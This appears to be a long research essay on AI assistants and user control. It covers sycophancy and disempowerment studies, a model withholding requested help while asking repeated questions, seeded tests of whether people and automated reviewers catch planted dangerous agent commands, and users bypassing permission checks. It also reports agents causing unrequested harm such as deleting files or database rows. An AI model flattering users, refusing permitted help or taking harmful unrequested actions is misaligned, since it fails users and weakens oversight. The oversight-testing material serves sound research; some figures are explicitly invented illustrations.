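A system that never pushes back can also leave a person with less control over her life. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. They consider a person disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't authentically hers, or her actions conflict with her values. They used an automated tool to rate each conversation's potential to disempower the user in these ways.

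Severe potential was rare. Its most common form, a risk of distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, though a service with 100 million conversations could still have tens of thousands of such cases. The risk was concentrated in personal subjects such as relationships. Some users had Claude write their romantic messages word for word and tell them how many hours to wait before sending them. Some who sent such messages later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Other users asked the model for permission to make everyday decisions, whereas in a permission prompt the system asks the user.

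Sharma and colleagues don't regard deference as harmful in itself, and people can sensibly hand over decisions they don't care about. They measured potential harm from single conversations, so they seldom knew what users did next. Their most useful finding for designers is that users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. A company that trains or judges its assistant by these ratings may therefore reward it for giving way to users.

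In *Adaptive Capitulation*, Lee (2026) tested how models respond when a distressed person asks for something that probably won't help. In each script, the user describes an awful day and says that people treat her as past her prime at thirty. She then asks which luxury item would make her look impressive, where to meet someone famous, or how to lose weight, perhaps with appetite suppressants and cosmetic surgery. Lee ran each script 100 times on three models in March 2026.

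| Model | Told the user that the purchase, partner or new body wouldn't solve the problem | Helped her pursue it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.6 | 93% | 0% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94% | 91% |
| Grok 4.1 | 96% | 99% |

Lee uses the term "adaptive capitulation" for a reply that sympathises with the user about an unkind world, tells her that a bag won't fix it, and then gives her detailed help choosing one. Claude avoided this by giving no shopping advice and asking an average of four questions per reply about her situation. Lee counts that as a failure too, because it denies her information she is entitled to.

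The percentages need to be read with caution. Lee used settings that make a model's replies nearly repeatable, so the 900 sessions amount to nine combinations of script and model, not 900 independent tests. The scoring also rests on a judgement about the user, because it counts any practical help as giving way, although a woman who has had a terrible day may also just want a good bag.

Lee proposes that the model briefly suggest one other way to see the problem, without contesting the person's goal. In the bag case, the model might reply, "A bag probably won't change how those people treat you. If you'd like one anyway, what's your budget?" Informing her once is the weakest response in the order, and it leaves the decision with her. Lee hasn't tested whether this helps anyone. For appetite suppressants, the model would need to mention the medical risks and the need for a doctor as well as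 self-worth.

### Asking a system to challenge you

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, want companies to go further and offer at least one mode trained for users' long-term well-being. They argue that because companies train models on which replies raters prefer, the models learn to produce what pleases people immediately. A summary or piece of code that pleases people usually serves them well too, but relationship advice that pleases them may not. If someone keeps asking whether a date who has gone silent is just busy, "don't overthink it" is comforting each time, but weeks of hearing it can delay an honest look at the situation.

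Users would choose among three roles for the system: a concierge that does what they ask, a collaborator that thinks with them, and a coach that challenges them. If the coach disagreed, it would briefly explain why by referring to the user's goals or to evidence, and the user could overrule it. Success would be measured by later outcomes, such as regret and progress towards the user's goals.

The autonomy-based objection is that nobody can train a model for well-being without deciding what a good life is. A company that thinks people should save more would build a coach that keeps urging them to spend less on holidays. Anderson and colleagues reply that users would choose the mode, see the reasons for any pushback and be able to leave. They admit that some paternalism would remain, because defaults and labels can steer people towards a mode, and they want someone to audit those as well.

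Anderson and colleagues' reply works best for people who know what they want help with. If a user asks her assistant to challenge any purchase over $500, it is carrying out her earlier decision when it questions a $600 flight. The reply is weaker for people who would benefit from a challenge but never turn the mode on. Anderson and colleagues would also have the mode watch for signs such as lost sleep or repeated requests for reassurance. A user who agreed to frank advice may not have agreed to this monitoring, so the interface should ask about each separately.

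### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

Both companies publish documents on how they want their models to treat a user's choices. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) says that Claude should speak frankly and treat people as "intelligent adults who are capable of determining what is good for them". It distinguishes helpfulness from pleasing the user and says that helpfulness should reflect care for her deeper interests. It lists lecturing people who haven't asked for it as a form of excessive caution that Claude should avoid. When a legal activity endangers only the user, it generally favours her autonomy over her welfare.

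OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which the company's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) describes as a framework for how models follow instructions, resolve conflicts, respect users' freedom and behave safely. The version that OpenAI announced in February 2025 in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* has a part called "Stay in bounds", which OpenAI says balances users' autonomy with precautions against helping to cause harm. Under that version, the model should not flatter users, and if a request seems to conflict with a user's wider goals, it should briefly raise the concern and then respect the user's decision.

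The two companies closely agree that, on private choices, a system should inform the user without preaching and let her decide. They differ more in method. Askell and colleagues generally prefer cultivating good judgement to imposing strict rules, and accept that this makes behaviour less predictable. OpenAI's document relies more on named rules and an order of authority. The commentator thezvi describes that order in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, with OpenAI's instructions first, then the developer's, then the user's.

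Neither document guarantees how a model will behave. Lee's test was about six weeks after Anthropic published the constitution, and Claude still withheld every shopping suggestion from an adult who had asked for one. She had said in her first message that she had felt like she was dying, which gave Claude some reason for care. But a designer can't assume that a model will warn a user once and then comply. The interface can enforce part of this outside the model by recording that the user has seen a warning about a purchase and removing repeats from later prompts.

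### Two hard cases

At 1 a.m. a woman tells her AI assistant to put her entire savings, $30,000, into one company's shares when the market opens. She has no dependants and the money is hers alone. The assistant should tell her one thing she may have forgotten: her $2,100 rent is due on Friday, and this purchase would leave nothing to pay it. It should then ask her to confirm, as it would for any large payment. The order can't go through before the market opens at 9:30, so she can reconsider until then without delaying the purchase, and the assistant should show her how to cancel.

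Demanding a reason would achieve little, because the assistant can't predict share prices and has no way to judge her answer. If she confirms, it shouldn't block the purchase to protect her from the loss. A company may still decide not to let its agent trade shares, as OpenAI did with Operator. That is reasonable if agents make too many mistakes with trades, and she can use her broker's app instead.

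The answer changes if the assistant sees messages from a stranger promising to double her money by noon. She may be acting on a lie, and if so, her choice isn't informed. The assistant should point to the messages, explain why they look like fraud and hold the order long enough for her to call her bank. This is still soft paternalism, as long as she can go ahead after considering the warning. If she ignores it, a bank with better evidence of fraud may be justified in stopping the payment, partly because the money could reach criminals who will use it against others.

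In the second case, the woman is angry about missed deadlines. Her client has told her in confidence that one of his colleagues is an alcoholic, and she tells the assistant to email this to all 60 people in the department. Asking her to confirm wouldn't protect the colleague, because she already wants to send the email and he is the one it would harm. The disclosure also can't be undone once people have read it. This holds whether or not the claim is true, so the assistant should decline to send the email and offer to write to the client about the deadlines. It shouldn't lock her email account, because that would stop her from writing to anyone.

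A reason matters much more here than with the shares. If the colleague drives the company's minibus, his drinking could kill someone, and saying nothing may do more harm than speaking up. The assistant could then help her write to the person responsible for safety, saying only what she knows and how she knows it. That protects the passengers without telling the other 59 people.

The order of responses is less helpful if the company ignores her warning and she wants to make it public. Others could then be seriously harmed whether the assistant helps or declines, and it can't reliably tell a conscientious warning from a grudge. It can't justify blocking her by claiming better judgement, but it also shouldn't publish an accusation it can't check. The most defensible course is probably to explain the legal risks, tell her which authority handles such complaints, and let her send any public statement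 herself.

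## Testing with users whether they can refuse

People may let through actions they don't want even when an interface has clear prompts, a stop button and an off switch. A designer can check for this with a seeded test, by planting an action that participants should refuse and recording whether they refuse it. The same test can show whether people refuse so much that the assistant is of little use to them.

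### Turning the five questions into tasks

Each of the five questions under "What makes a refusal real" can become a task with a measure:

| Question | What the participant does | What the researcher records |
|---|---|---|
| Does the chance to refuse come in time? | Stops the assistant after it starts deleting the wrong emails | Seconds from the first alert to the stop |
| Does the person understand what she is refusing? | Supervises a day's work that includes a planted action | Catch rate, wanted actions refused by mistake, and whether she can say afterwards what she refused |
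| Is refusing as easy as accepting? | Accepts one request and declines a similar one | Steps and seconds for each |
| Does the refusal take effect? | Refuses or stops, then carries on working | Actions the assistant completes afterwards |
| Is refusing free of penalty? | Finishes the task without the assistant | Whether she can finish, and what else stopped working |

The catch rate means little without the number of wanted actions refused, because someone who denies every request has a perfect catch rate. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* therefore reports the two results separately.

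Some responses fall between catching an action and missing it. In *To Tab or Not to Tab*, Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026) studied students who accepted or ignored code suggested by an AI, and gave a separate label to suggestions that a student accepted and then immediately deleted. A participant may likewise approve a purchase and immediately press stop. The researcher should record this separately, because a user who changes their mind after approving can still delete a calendar entry but can't unsend an email.

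Researchers should count what happens after a user stops the assistant by checking the mail server or booking site, not the assistant's own screen. They should also measure whether people's interventions succeed, not only whether people notice trouble. *ParallelPilot* (2026) tested a tool for supervising several programming agents at once. Participants got better at spotting that an agent needed help, but their interventions did not become significantly more successful.

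The last measure of understanding is what participants remember. *Let the Agent Do It?* found that users care whether they can work out afterwards what happened. At the end of the session, the researcher can ask, "What did you turn down, and what will happen now?" and compare the answer with the log. Participants should see a list of what the assistant did only after they answer, because the list would remind them. Yan's experiment ended with such a list, and people marked each completed action as "Fine with it", "Not what I wanted" or "Not sure".

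### One dangerous command among the prompts

The 13.6% catch rate used earlier to calculate when a question is worth asking comes from a seeded test that Anthropic commissioned in 2026. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and had them work in an environment set up for the study rather than on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. Only the displayed text had changed, so approving it did no damage.

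Only 143 of the 1,053 refused. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. Anthropic's automated review blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, and its rate did not fall as sessions got longer. From the company's figures one can work out how often the two agreed:

| | Automated review blocked it | Automated review allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
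| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

For commands like these, a tired person adds almost nothing to a good automated check. If both had been checking, they would have stopped 943 commands, six more than the automated review stopped alone.

With a sample this large, chance accounts for only about two percentage points either way, but what the figures mean is less certain. Anthropic doesn't report how many safe commands the testers refused or its review blocked in this study, and a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Each tester also saw only one dangerous command, so the 17% and the 5% come from different people. Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor randomly chose when each tester saw it. If it didn't, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

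Anthropic was also testing its own product, although it helps that an outside vendor ran the sessions. The automated review is built to block "clearly dangerous" commands, so the 89% doesn't apply to actions that only a particular user would mind.

### What changes when people have something to lose

The testers had nothing of their own at stake, and an older study suggests how much that matters. In *The Emperor's New Security Indicators*, Schechter, Dhamija and colleagues (2007) asked 67 customers of one bank to look up details on its website. Some logged in to their own accounts. Others played the role of a doctor and used a test account, and half of that group also read that the doctor worried about security. At the last login, a full-page warning against continuing replaced the password page.

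Among participants whose behaviour the researchers could confirm, 22 of 35 role-players (63%) went on to enter the password, compared with 8 of 22 people (36%) using their own accounts. People whose passwords protected their own money therefore refused about 1.7 times as often as the role-players. If the same ratio applied to Anthropic's testers, they would have caught about 23% of the dangerous commands, still far below 89%.

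That comparison is rough because the two warnings were very different, and the bank study was small. Across all the warnings, people using their own accounts behaved significantly more safely than all the role-players combined, but not significantly more safely than the role-players who had read nothing about security. Patrick argues in *Commentary on new usable security research* that the study overstates how often people ignore such warnings, because taking part in research changes how they behave. Someone in a Harvard classroom may assume, for example, that the university wouldn't let her lose her savings.

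Other features of a test, such as its short length and frequent planted actions, raise the catch rate. Nobody can say in general which effect is larger, so a seeded test is more useful for comparing two versions of a prompt under the same conditions than for predicting how many mistakes people will catch at home.

A researcher can also give participants a small amount of their own money to lose. For example, she could give each participant a $20 allowance for the session and explain that any purchase the participant didn't want will come out of it.

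### Why opinions can't replace the test

Asking people whether they feel in control is much easier than planting an action. But participants in Yan's experiment felt about equally in control under all three permission designs, even though some designs protected them better than others. Satisfaction is an even poorer guide. In a survey of 153 people reported in *Verification Without Distrust* (2026), chatbot users rated their satisfaction at 4.22 on average and their sense of control at only 3.33.

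*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) compared how well people thought they checked AI's work with how well they actually did. The researchers first interviewed 12 regular AI users. Some said they deliberately skipped checks on work that didn't matter much. Others realised only later that they had stopped checking. One said an AI's citation of an article that didn't exist "snapped me out of it". Another participant pointed out that a long exchange can be little more than "yes", "no" and "this did not work, fix this", so the number of messages someone sends doesn't show how closely they are paying attention.

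In the experiment that followed, 36 people who knew basic Python each completed six short programming tasks with an AI agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it had a visible fault that made the automatic checks fail. In the remaining two, it had a silent fault that the checks didn't detect. The instructions had explained that the checks covered only basic functions. In one task with a silent fault, a billing program ignored refunds. Running the example supplied with the task wouldn't reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should then be zero.

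Participants found and fixed the silent fault in 28 of 71 tasks (39%). In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed it (79%), they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their confidence became no more accurate after they saw, halfway through the session, how their first three solutions had done.

In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants did at least one check beyond the required one, but many of these checks were too general, such as asking the agent to look over its own work. In 35 tasks a participant's check produced evidence of the fault, but in five of these the participant didn't recognise it, and in four they recognised the fault but failed to fix it. Recording whether someone opened the "details" link in a permission prompt is therefore a weak measure, because they may have read the price when the mistake was in the date.

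The researchers also looked for signs of attention that didn't depend on anyone's opinion. Participants wore smart glasses that tracked their gaze and a watch that measured heart rate and breathing. The watch readings did not distinguish caught faults from missed ones, and the pulse signal from the glasses was too noisy to use. The gaze results were inconsistent. People's eyes paused fewer times a minute in the tasks where they caught the fault (147 times, compared with 167), but the pattern reversed among the 16 people who caught one silent fault and missed the other.

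Time was more informative. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. They also spent a larger share of their time not typing when they fixed it. But speed alone can mislead. Hutchison and colleagues planted wrong suggestions in the work of 55 programming students, such as code that counted down where it should have counted up. Students who accepted a larger share of suggestions with a single keypress tended to fail more of these checks (a correlation of 0.73, where 1 is a perfect correlation). The time they spent looking at suggestions was only weakly related to failing (−0.26).

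People's opinions of their own thoroughness are still useful. Sixteen people caught one silent fault and missed the other, and they rated themselves about 0.9 points more thorough on the one they caught, on a five-point scale. A person's rating may therefore show when they were more careful than usual, but it can't show whether they were careful enough.

Participants in the experiment caught one silent fault 75% of the time and another only 8% of the time, so the catch rate depends heavily on what the researcher plants. Researchers comparing two versions of a prompt therefore need to plant the same action in both. Participants were also more alert after a mistake they could see. They fixed 12 of 24 silent faults that came straight after a visible one, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the difference may be chance, but it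 is a good reason to separate planted actions with ordinary work. Participants fixed 28% of silent faults in the first half and 51% in the second, so a team that repairs its interface should retest it with new people.

### How many people to test

Many designers learn that five users are enough. That advice comes from Nielsen (2000), in *Why You Only Need to Test with 5 Users*, who found that a single user exposes 31% of an interface's problems on average. The formula behind it is:

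Chance of seeing a fault at least once = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Here p is the share of people whom the fault affects and n is the number of people tested. For a fault that affects 30% of people, five users give 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. For rarer faults the chance is much lower:

| Share of people affected | 5 users | 15 users | 30 users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 83% | 99.5% | Almost certain |
| 10% | 41% | 79% | 96% |
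| 5% | 23% | 54% | 79% |
| 1% | 5% | 14% | 26% |

MeasuringU's *Will Five Users Really Find 85% Of All Usability Problems?* also argues that five users reveal most of the obvious problems but only a few of the others. A test with five people is a sensible way to find a button that nobody understands, but it is too small to show that a stop control works, because it would usually miss a fault that leaves one person in 20 unable to stop the assistant.

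A test without failures is also weaker evidence than it seems. If 10% of all users would fail, a group of 30 would still have about a 4% chance of including none of them. As a rule of thumb, when nobody fails, the true failure rate could be as high as 3 divided by the number of people tested, which is 10% for 30 people. Showing that fewer than 1% of users fail would require testing about 300 people without a single failure.

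Comparing two prompts takes more people than most teams expect. If one has a true catch rate of 60% and the other 80%, a researcher needs about 80 people per prompt to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Testing 20 people with four planted actions each isn't equivalent to testing 80 people with one each, because someone who clicks without reading will probably miss all four.

Software can test some of the measures without people. For example, whether the assistant does anything after a stop doesn't depend on who pressed the button, so a script can press it 1,000 times at different points in different tasks. Participants can then spend their time on the measures that need people.

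### Whom to recruit

Makers of medical devices have to think about this more carefully than most, and their main guide in the US is the FDA's *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2026). The FDA first issued it in 2016 and revised it in August 2026. According to Emergo by UL's *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026), the revision did not fundamentally change what the FDA expects of the final tests with users.

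The FDA's 2016 guidance on medical devices recommends testing with at least 15 people from each group that would use the device differently, for instance because of age, reading ability or a physical impairment. A company's own employees shouldn't take part, and participants should get no more training than real customers would. The guidance also rules out asking people to think aloud in the final test, because they wouldn't do so in normal use. Someone who has to explain each answer to a permission prompt will probably read the prompt more carefully than usual.

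Tests of a travel assistant should include a group of people who use assistive technology, such as a screen reader, voice control or a single switch, and they should take the test on their own devices with their own settings. The overall success rate can hide their difficulties. Suppose 60 people take a test, 15 of whom use screen readers. If five of those 15 can't stop the assistant and everyone else can, the overall success rate is 92%, but the rate for screen reader users is 67%.

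Novices matter too, whether they are new to AI or to the task itself. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, beginners at Python fixed about 17% of silent faults and advanced programmers 57%, though these groups had only six and seven people. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. A team that recruits people who are new to AI but fly every week could miss the users who most need help, such as someone who has never changed a ticket and doesn't know that a cheap fare may be non-refundable.

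### Planting an action ethically

A seeded test works only if participants don't know what the researcher has planted, so it involves some deception. Schechter and colleagues followed a strict rule that researchers may deceive people only into believing they are less safe than they are. The connection to the bank stayed secure despite the warnings, and the software never recorded a password. Ethics boards at Harvard and MIT approved the plan, and at the end the researchers told all the participants what they had done and how to recognise a real attack.

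The same rule suits an AI assistant. Researchers can use the $20 allowance if everyone receives the full amount at the end, but they should not connect the assistant to someone's real inbox and tell her that nothing could go wrong. The consent form can explain that researchers will watch how people supervise an assistant, and that participants can leave at any time, without mentioning refusal. The planted action should be unwelcome but not distressing, such as a ticket for the wrong date rather than a message about a death in the family.

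Anthropic's method of changing only the words in the prompt is very safe, but it can't be used to test whether a refusal takes effect, because there is no dangerous action to block. Testing that requires the assistant to attempt a real action on a copy of the inbox or booking site. Afterwards, the researcher should tell participants which action was planted and that many people miss such actions, so that nobody feels foolish.

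### Setting pass marks beforehand

The FDA tells companies to define success for each task before the test. Otherwise, a team that has spent a year on its prompt may see a catch rate of 70% and decide that 70% is good enough.

The pass mark for a prompt should depend on the harm it is meant to prevent. Suppose 10 in every 1,000 flight changes are unwanted, and each takes an hour on the phone to fix. By the formula for when a question is worth asking, a 10-second prompt must catch at least 28% of the unwanted changes to save any time. At that rate, about seven in every 1,000 changes would still go through unwanted. If the team decides that no more than one in 1,000 should, the prompt must catch 90%.

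Some measures should allow no failures. The assistant should never start a new action after the user stops it, and declining should never take more steps than accepting. A presentation published by the National Academies gives an example of a looser target, that at least 90% of people should succeed the first time without instructions, but only for tasks where safety isn't at risk.

Even if a design passes, the team still needs to investigate the remaining failures. For the FDA, the main purpose of these tests is to find the causes of errors, and it wants companies to discuss every error with the person who made it. If 27 of 30 people catch the wrong ticket, the success rate is 90%, but with so few people the 95% confidence interval runs from about 74% to 97%. The three people who missed it may all have overlooked the date for the same reason, which the team can fix.

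### A test sheet for the travel assistant

Everything in this example is invented, including the results.

The test has 30 participants, 15 sighted people and 15 who use screen readers. Eleven have never changed a flight, and none works for the company. They use their own phones, connected to copies of an inbox, a calendar and a booking site, and each person has a $20 allowance. The usual cap of 50 deletions is off, so that the test measures only the stop control. Participants use the assistant to move a Denver trip to Friday 12 March and deal with the morning's mail. Ten of the prompts concern actions the participant wants. The test also includes two planted actions. The ninth prompt offers a ticket for Friday 19 March instead, and near the end the assistant starts deleting the client's emails and the phone gives an alert. The last step is to switch the assistant off and finish the booking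 by hand.

| Measure | Pass mark | Sighted | Screen reader | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused the wrong ticket | 27 of 30, with at least 13 in each group | 14 of 15 | 13 of 15 | Pass |
| Wanted actions refused | At most 5% | 4 of 150 | 5 of 150 | Pass |
| Steps to decline and to accept | No more to decline | 1 and 1 | 3 and 3 | Pass |
| Stopped the assistant within 15 seconds of the alert | At least 14 in each group | 15 of 15 | 6 of 15 | **Fail** |
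| Actions started after the stop | None | 0 | 0 | Pass |
| Said correctly what they had refused or stopped | At least 13 in each group | 14 of 15 | 13 of 15 | Pass |
| Finished the booking by hand | At least 14 in each group | 15 of 15 | 14 of 15 | Pass |

The nine screen reader users who missed the time limit took a median of 44 seconds to stop the assistant. At two deletions a second, the speed used in the earlier stop-delay calculation, the assistant would delete 88 emails in that time. The recordings showed that the delay came from the position of the stop button. A screen reader reached it only after the activity log, and every deletion added a line to the log, so the button got further away the longer the assistant ran. Four of the nine still rated the button easy to use.

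The designers moved the button to the start of every screen, added a gesture that stops the assistant from anywhere in the app, and had the log announce new lines only on request. They then tested the new version with 15 other screen reader users. All 15 stopped the assistant in time, taking a median of 8 seconds. A quieter log might make people less aware of what the assistant was doing, so the designers also repeated the ticket task. In that test, 14 of the 15 refused the wrong ticket.

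With 15 successes out of 15, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 18%, so the designers restored the cap on deletions before releasing the new version.

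## What records of use show about a failing interface

A seeded test lasts about an hour and involves a few dozen people. Once the travel assistant is on sale, its designers can also count what thousands of customers refuse, allow, interrupt and undo with their own mail and money at stake. But the log doesn't record which actions the customers wanted, so the most obvious figure, the share of prompts they refuse, is hard to interpret.

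A low refusal rate can mean that people are content with what the assistant does. It can also mean that they don't know they can refuse, are too tired to read the prompts, or think refusing won't change anything.

### Two interfaces with the same approval rate

Suppose two companies each log 1,000 permission prompts and 30 refusals:

| | Careful users | Tired users |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted actions among the 1,000 | 30 | 100 |
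| Unwanted actions refused | 30 | 14 |
| Wanted actions refused by mistake | 0 | 16 |
| Approval rate | 97% | 97% |
| Catch rate | 100% | 14% |
| Unwanted actions that went ahead | 0 | 86 |

The careful users and the tired users both have an approval rate of 97%, the same as for permission prompts in Claude Code. The careful users block every action they don't want. The tired users let through 86 unwanted actions and block 16 that they wanted.

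The number of refusals depends on three quantities that the log doesn't contain:

Refusals = U × d + (N − U) × f

N is the number of prompts, which the company knows. U is the number of unwanted actions, d is the catch rate, and f is the share of wanted actions that people refuse by mistake. For the tired users, U is 100, d is 14% and f is about 1.8%, which gives 30 refusals, but many other combinations give the same total.

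Tracking the refusal rate over time doesn't show why it changes. If refusals fall from 30 to 10 per 1,000, the assistant may have learned to avoid unwanted actions, or its users may have stopped reading the requests. A real log probably also includes both careful and careless users. In the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?*, 47.7% of practitioners said they read permission requests carefully. Response times help distinguish the two groups only at the extremes, such as when someone answers a long prompt in half a second.

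A better check is to ask people about a random sample of the actions they approved. Each question should show the action, as in "On Tuesday the assistant moved your hotel booking to Friday. Did you want that?" The tired users did not want 86 of the 970 actions they approved, or about 9%. A random sample of 50 of those approved actions would have a 99% chance of including at least one unwanted action, while the careful users' sample would include none. Fifty questions spread over many customers would take little of each person's attention.

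Companies can also look for harm in sessions where people approved each step. Anthropic had a model re-grade Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automated review. These percentages cover only flagged sessions, not ordinary use, and the people who chose automated review may have been doing different work. They do show that manual approval can fail to prevent serious harm.

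### Why so few Firefox users turned AI off

The same ambiguity affects off switches. In February 2026 Mozilla gave its Firefox browser a switch that blocks current and future generative AI features, along with pop-ups promoting them. Mozilla's *AI controls are coming to Firefox* explains that people can instead manage features one by one, including translation, link previews and a sidebar chatbot, and that their choices persist across updates.

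Anthony Enzor-DeMeo, Mozilla's chief executive, rushed out a switch for turning off AI in Firefox after users objected to his plans for AI in the browser. "Almost nobody used it," he wrote in *Trust is earned. Consent is asked. AI skipped both* (2026). In the months after the launch, about 1% of users turned AI off completely and 3% turned off particular features. The Next Web's *Firefox's AI kill switch exists. Only 1% of users have flipped it* puts Firefox's monthly users at around 200 million, so 1% could be as many as two million people.

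Enzor-DeMeo concludes that being able to opt out matters most, even if few people do. He warns against reading the figures as proof that people love AI, and cites a Pew survey in which 59% of US adults weren't confident that US companies would develop and use it responsibly. In Thurrott's *Ajit Varma on the Future of Firefox and the Open Web*, Varma, the head of Firefox, similarly calls the choice "more important than whether people even use it".

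Mozilla may be right that people value being able to turn AI off, even if few do so. Few people ever use a fire exit, and most would still object to a building without one. But the fact that 1% of users turned AI off isn't evidence for this view, because Mozilla could have drawn the same conclusion if 40% had.

Several other explanations fit the figure. The Next Web suggests that people who had demanded the switch either didn't follow through or found features such as translation useful enough to keep. Enzor-DeMeo partly supports this, reporting that people were more likely to turn off features that felt closer to generative AI. According to Varma, many users miss translation after blocking everything, so Firefox puts it at the top of the list of features they can turn back on.

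Many users may have had little to gain by blocking the chatbot sidebar because they had never opened it. In Fast Company Middle East's *Firefox wants to be the anti-Chrome browser for the AI era*, Varma says that only 5% of users had tried it.

Others may not know about the switch. It is a single toggle in the General settings panel, and Mozilla's *Choose the level of AI integration in your browser with Firefox* describes it as "easily located", but that helps only people who look for it. If only 2% of users had ever opened that panel, the 1% who turned AI off would be half of everyone who saw the switch.

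People choose differently when an interface asks them directly. EU rules require phones to ask users to pick a browser, and Fast Company Middle East reports that this has led to more than six million new Firefox installations. Those people could have installed it before they were asked. Choosing a browser isn't the same as refusing AI, but the example is a good reason not to treat an untouched setting as a decision.

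The figure may also leave out the people who object most. When Mozilla announced its AI plans, a web developer who writes at hidde.blog was already using a version of Firefox that others had built without AI. People who switch like this aren't counted as turning AI off in Firefox. Those who stay can stop sending Mozilla data about which features they use, as Mozilla's *Manage technical and interaction data collection settings in Firefox* explains. If the 1% comes from that data, it could be too low, because people who dislike AI may also dislike data collection. For example, if 10% of users sent no such data and 20% of them had turned AI off, the true rate would be nearly 3% when the recorded rate was 1%.

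Mozilla could separate most of these explanations with a few measurements. It could measure what share of users have opened the settings panel, and what share of those then turned something off, to see how much depends on awareness. A short survey could ask people whether they know about the switch, want AI in the browser, and expect the switch to work. The last answer would identify those who are resigned. A stronger test would ask a random group of users a neutral question, with "all", "some" and "no" AI features as equal options and none preselected. If 15% of them chose "no", the 1% would mostly reflect where the switch is.

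Enzor-DeMeo's own explanation needs a different test. Mozilla could tell one random group about the switch and leave another to find it, then compare how many people in each group stay with Firefox, try its AI features and say they trust it. If the first group did better on these measures even though hardly anyone in it used the switch, that would be good evidence that being able to opt out matters to people who don't do so.

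### When people work around the controls

People who find a control too tiresome or too crude often work around it instead of complaining. The woman with the Denver trip might write her sister's visit in a paper diary because she can let the assistant read only all of her calendar or none of it. No refusal appears in the log, although she has refused to share the visit. A designer can tell from the workaround which control is missing, in this case a way to keep single entries private.

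By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule allowing some terminal commands in advance, and Anthropic reports that this share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. 62% of users had bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for terminal commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks bypassed.

Standing rules are a warning sign when they are very broad. A programmer who lets the agent run her tests without asking is using a rule as its designers intended. But Anthropic reports that 5% of users allowed any command and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python program can delete files or send data elsewhere. It isn't clear whether these are percentages of all active users or only of those with rules. Either way, about half or more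 of the people who wrote rules had given the agent almost unlimited permission. Many of them probably wanted to stop a particular prompt and chose a rule that covered far more.

Bypassing the checks can also be sensible. Some programmers run an agent in a sandbox, a closed environment where it can't reach anything important. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, 82.2% of respondents were more willing to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. So the 25% of sessions that began with checks bypassed come from both people who had contained the agent in another way and people who had given up on the prompts. To tell them apart, a company can count how many of these sessions ran in a sandbox. It can also cut the number of prompts for a random group of users and see whether they stop bypassing the checks.

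The second group is at risk. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported cases of agents damaging people's files. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without approval prompts. Some users accepted the danger because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts per session. The reports cover only cases where something went wrong, so they can't show how often bypassing the checks leads to damage.

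Blocking a workaround without fixing its cause may just return people to approving prompts without reading them. Anthropic's automated review suspends any user-written rule broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code, and restores it when the user switches to another mode. This closes a dangerous gap, but the rule no longer does what the user expects, so the settings should mark it as inactive and give the reason.

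### Why automatic approval and interruptions can rise together

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), a study of Claude Code, found that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt more often. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of them. By 750 sessions, the share had risen to over 40%. People with around 10 sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, while more experienced users did so in around 9%. A turn is the period from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

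Anthropic's explanation is that people change how they supervise. Those who approve every action rarely need to interrupt, while those who have turned off approval prompts step in when something goes wrong.

A calculation with invented interruption rates shows that this could account for the whole increase. Suppose people interrupt 1% of turns when they approve each action and 21% when they don't, and both kinds of session have the same number of turns:

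- **New users:** 80% × 1% + 20% × 21% = 5%
- **Experienced users:** 60% × 1% + 40% × 21% = 9%

As people in this example gain experience, they use automatic approval more often, but none of them watches the agent more closely. Comparing the interruption rates in the two kinds of session would show whether anything like this happened.

There are other explanations. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that Claude Code's default at the time pushed new users towards approving each action. The people who reached 750 sessions had also signed up in September 2025 or later, so they were unusually heavy users. People who disliked the product had probably left before reaching that many sessions. Following the same people over time on tasks of similar difficulty would address most of these problems.

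People also interrupt an agent for reasons other than refusal. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by cause. Most commonly, users were supplying missing technical context or a correction (32%). In 17% of cases the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone. A company that counts all of these as objections will overestimate how often its agent does something unwanted.

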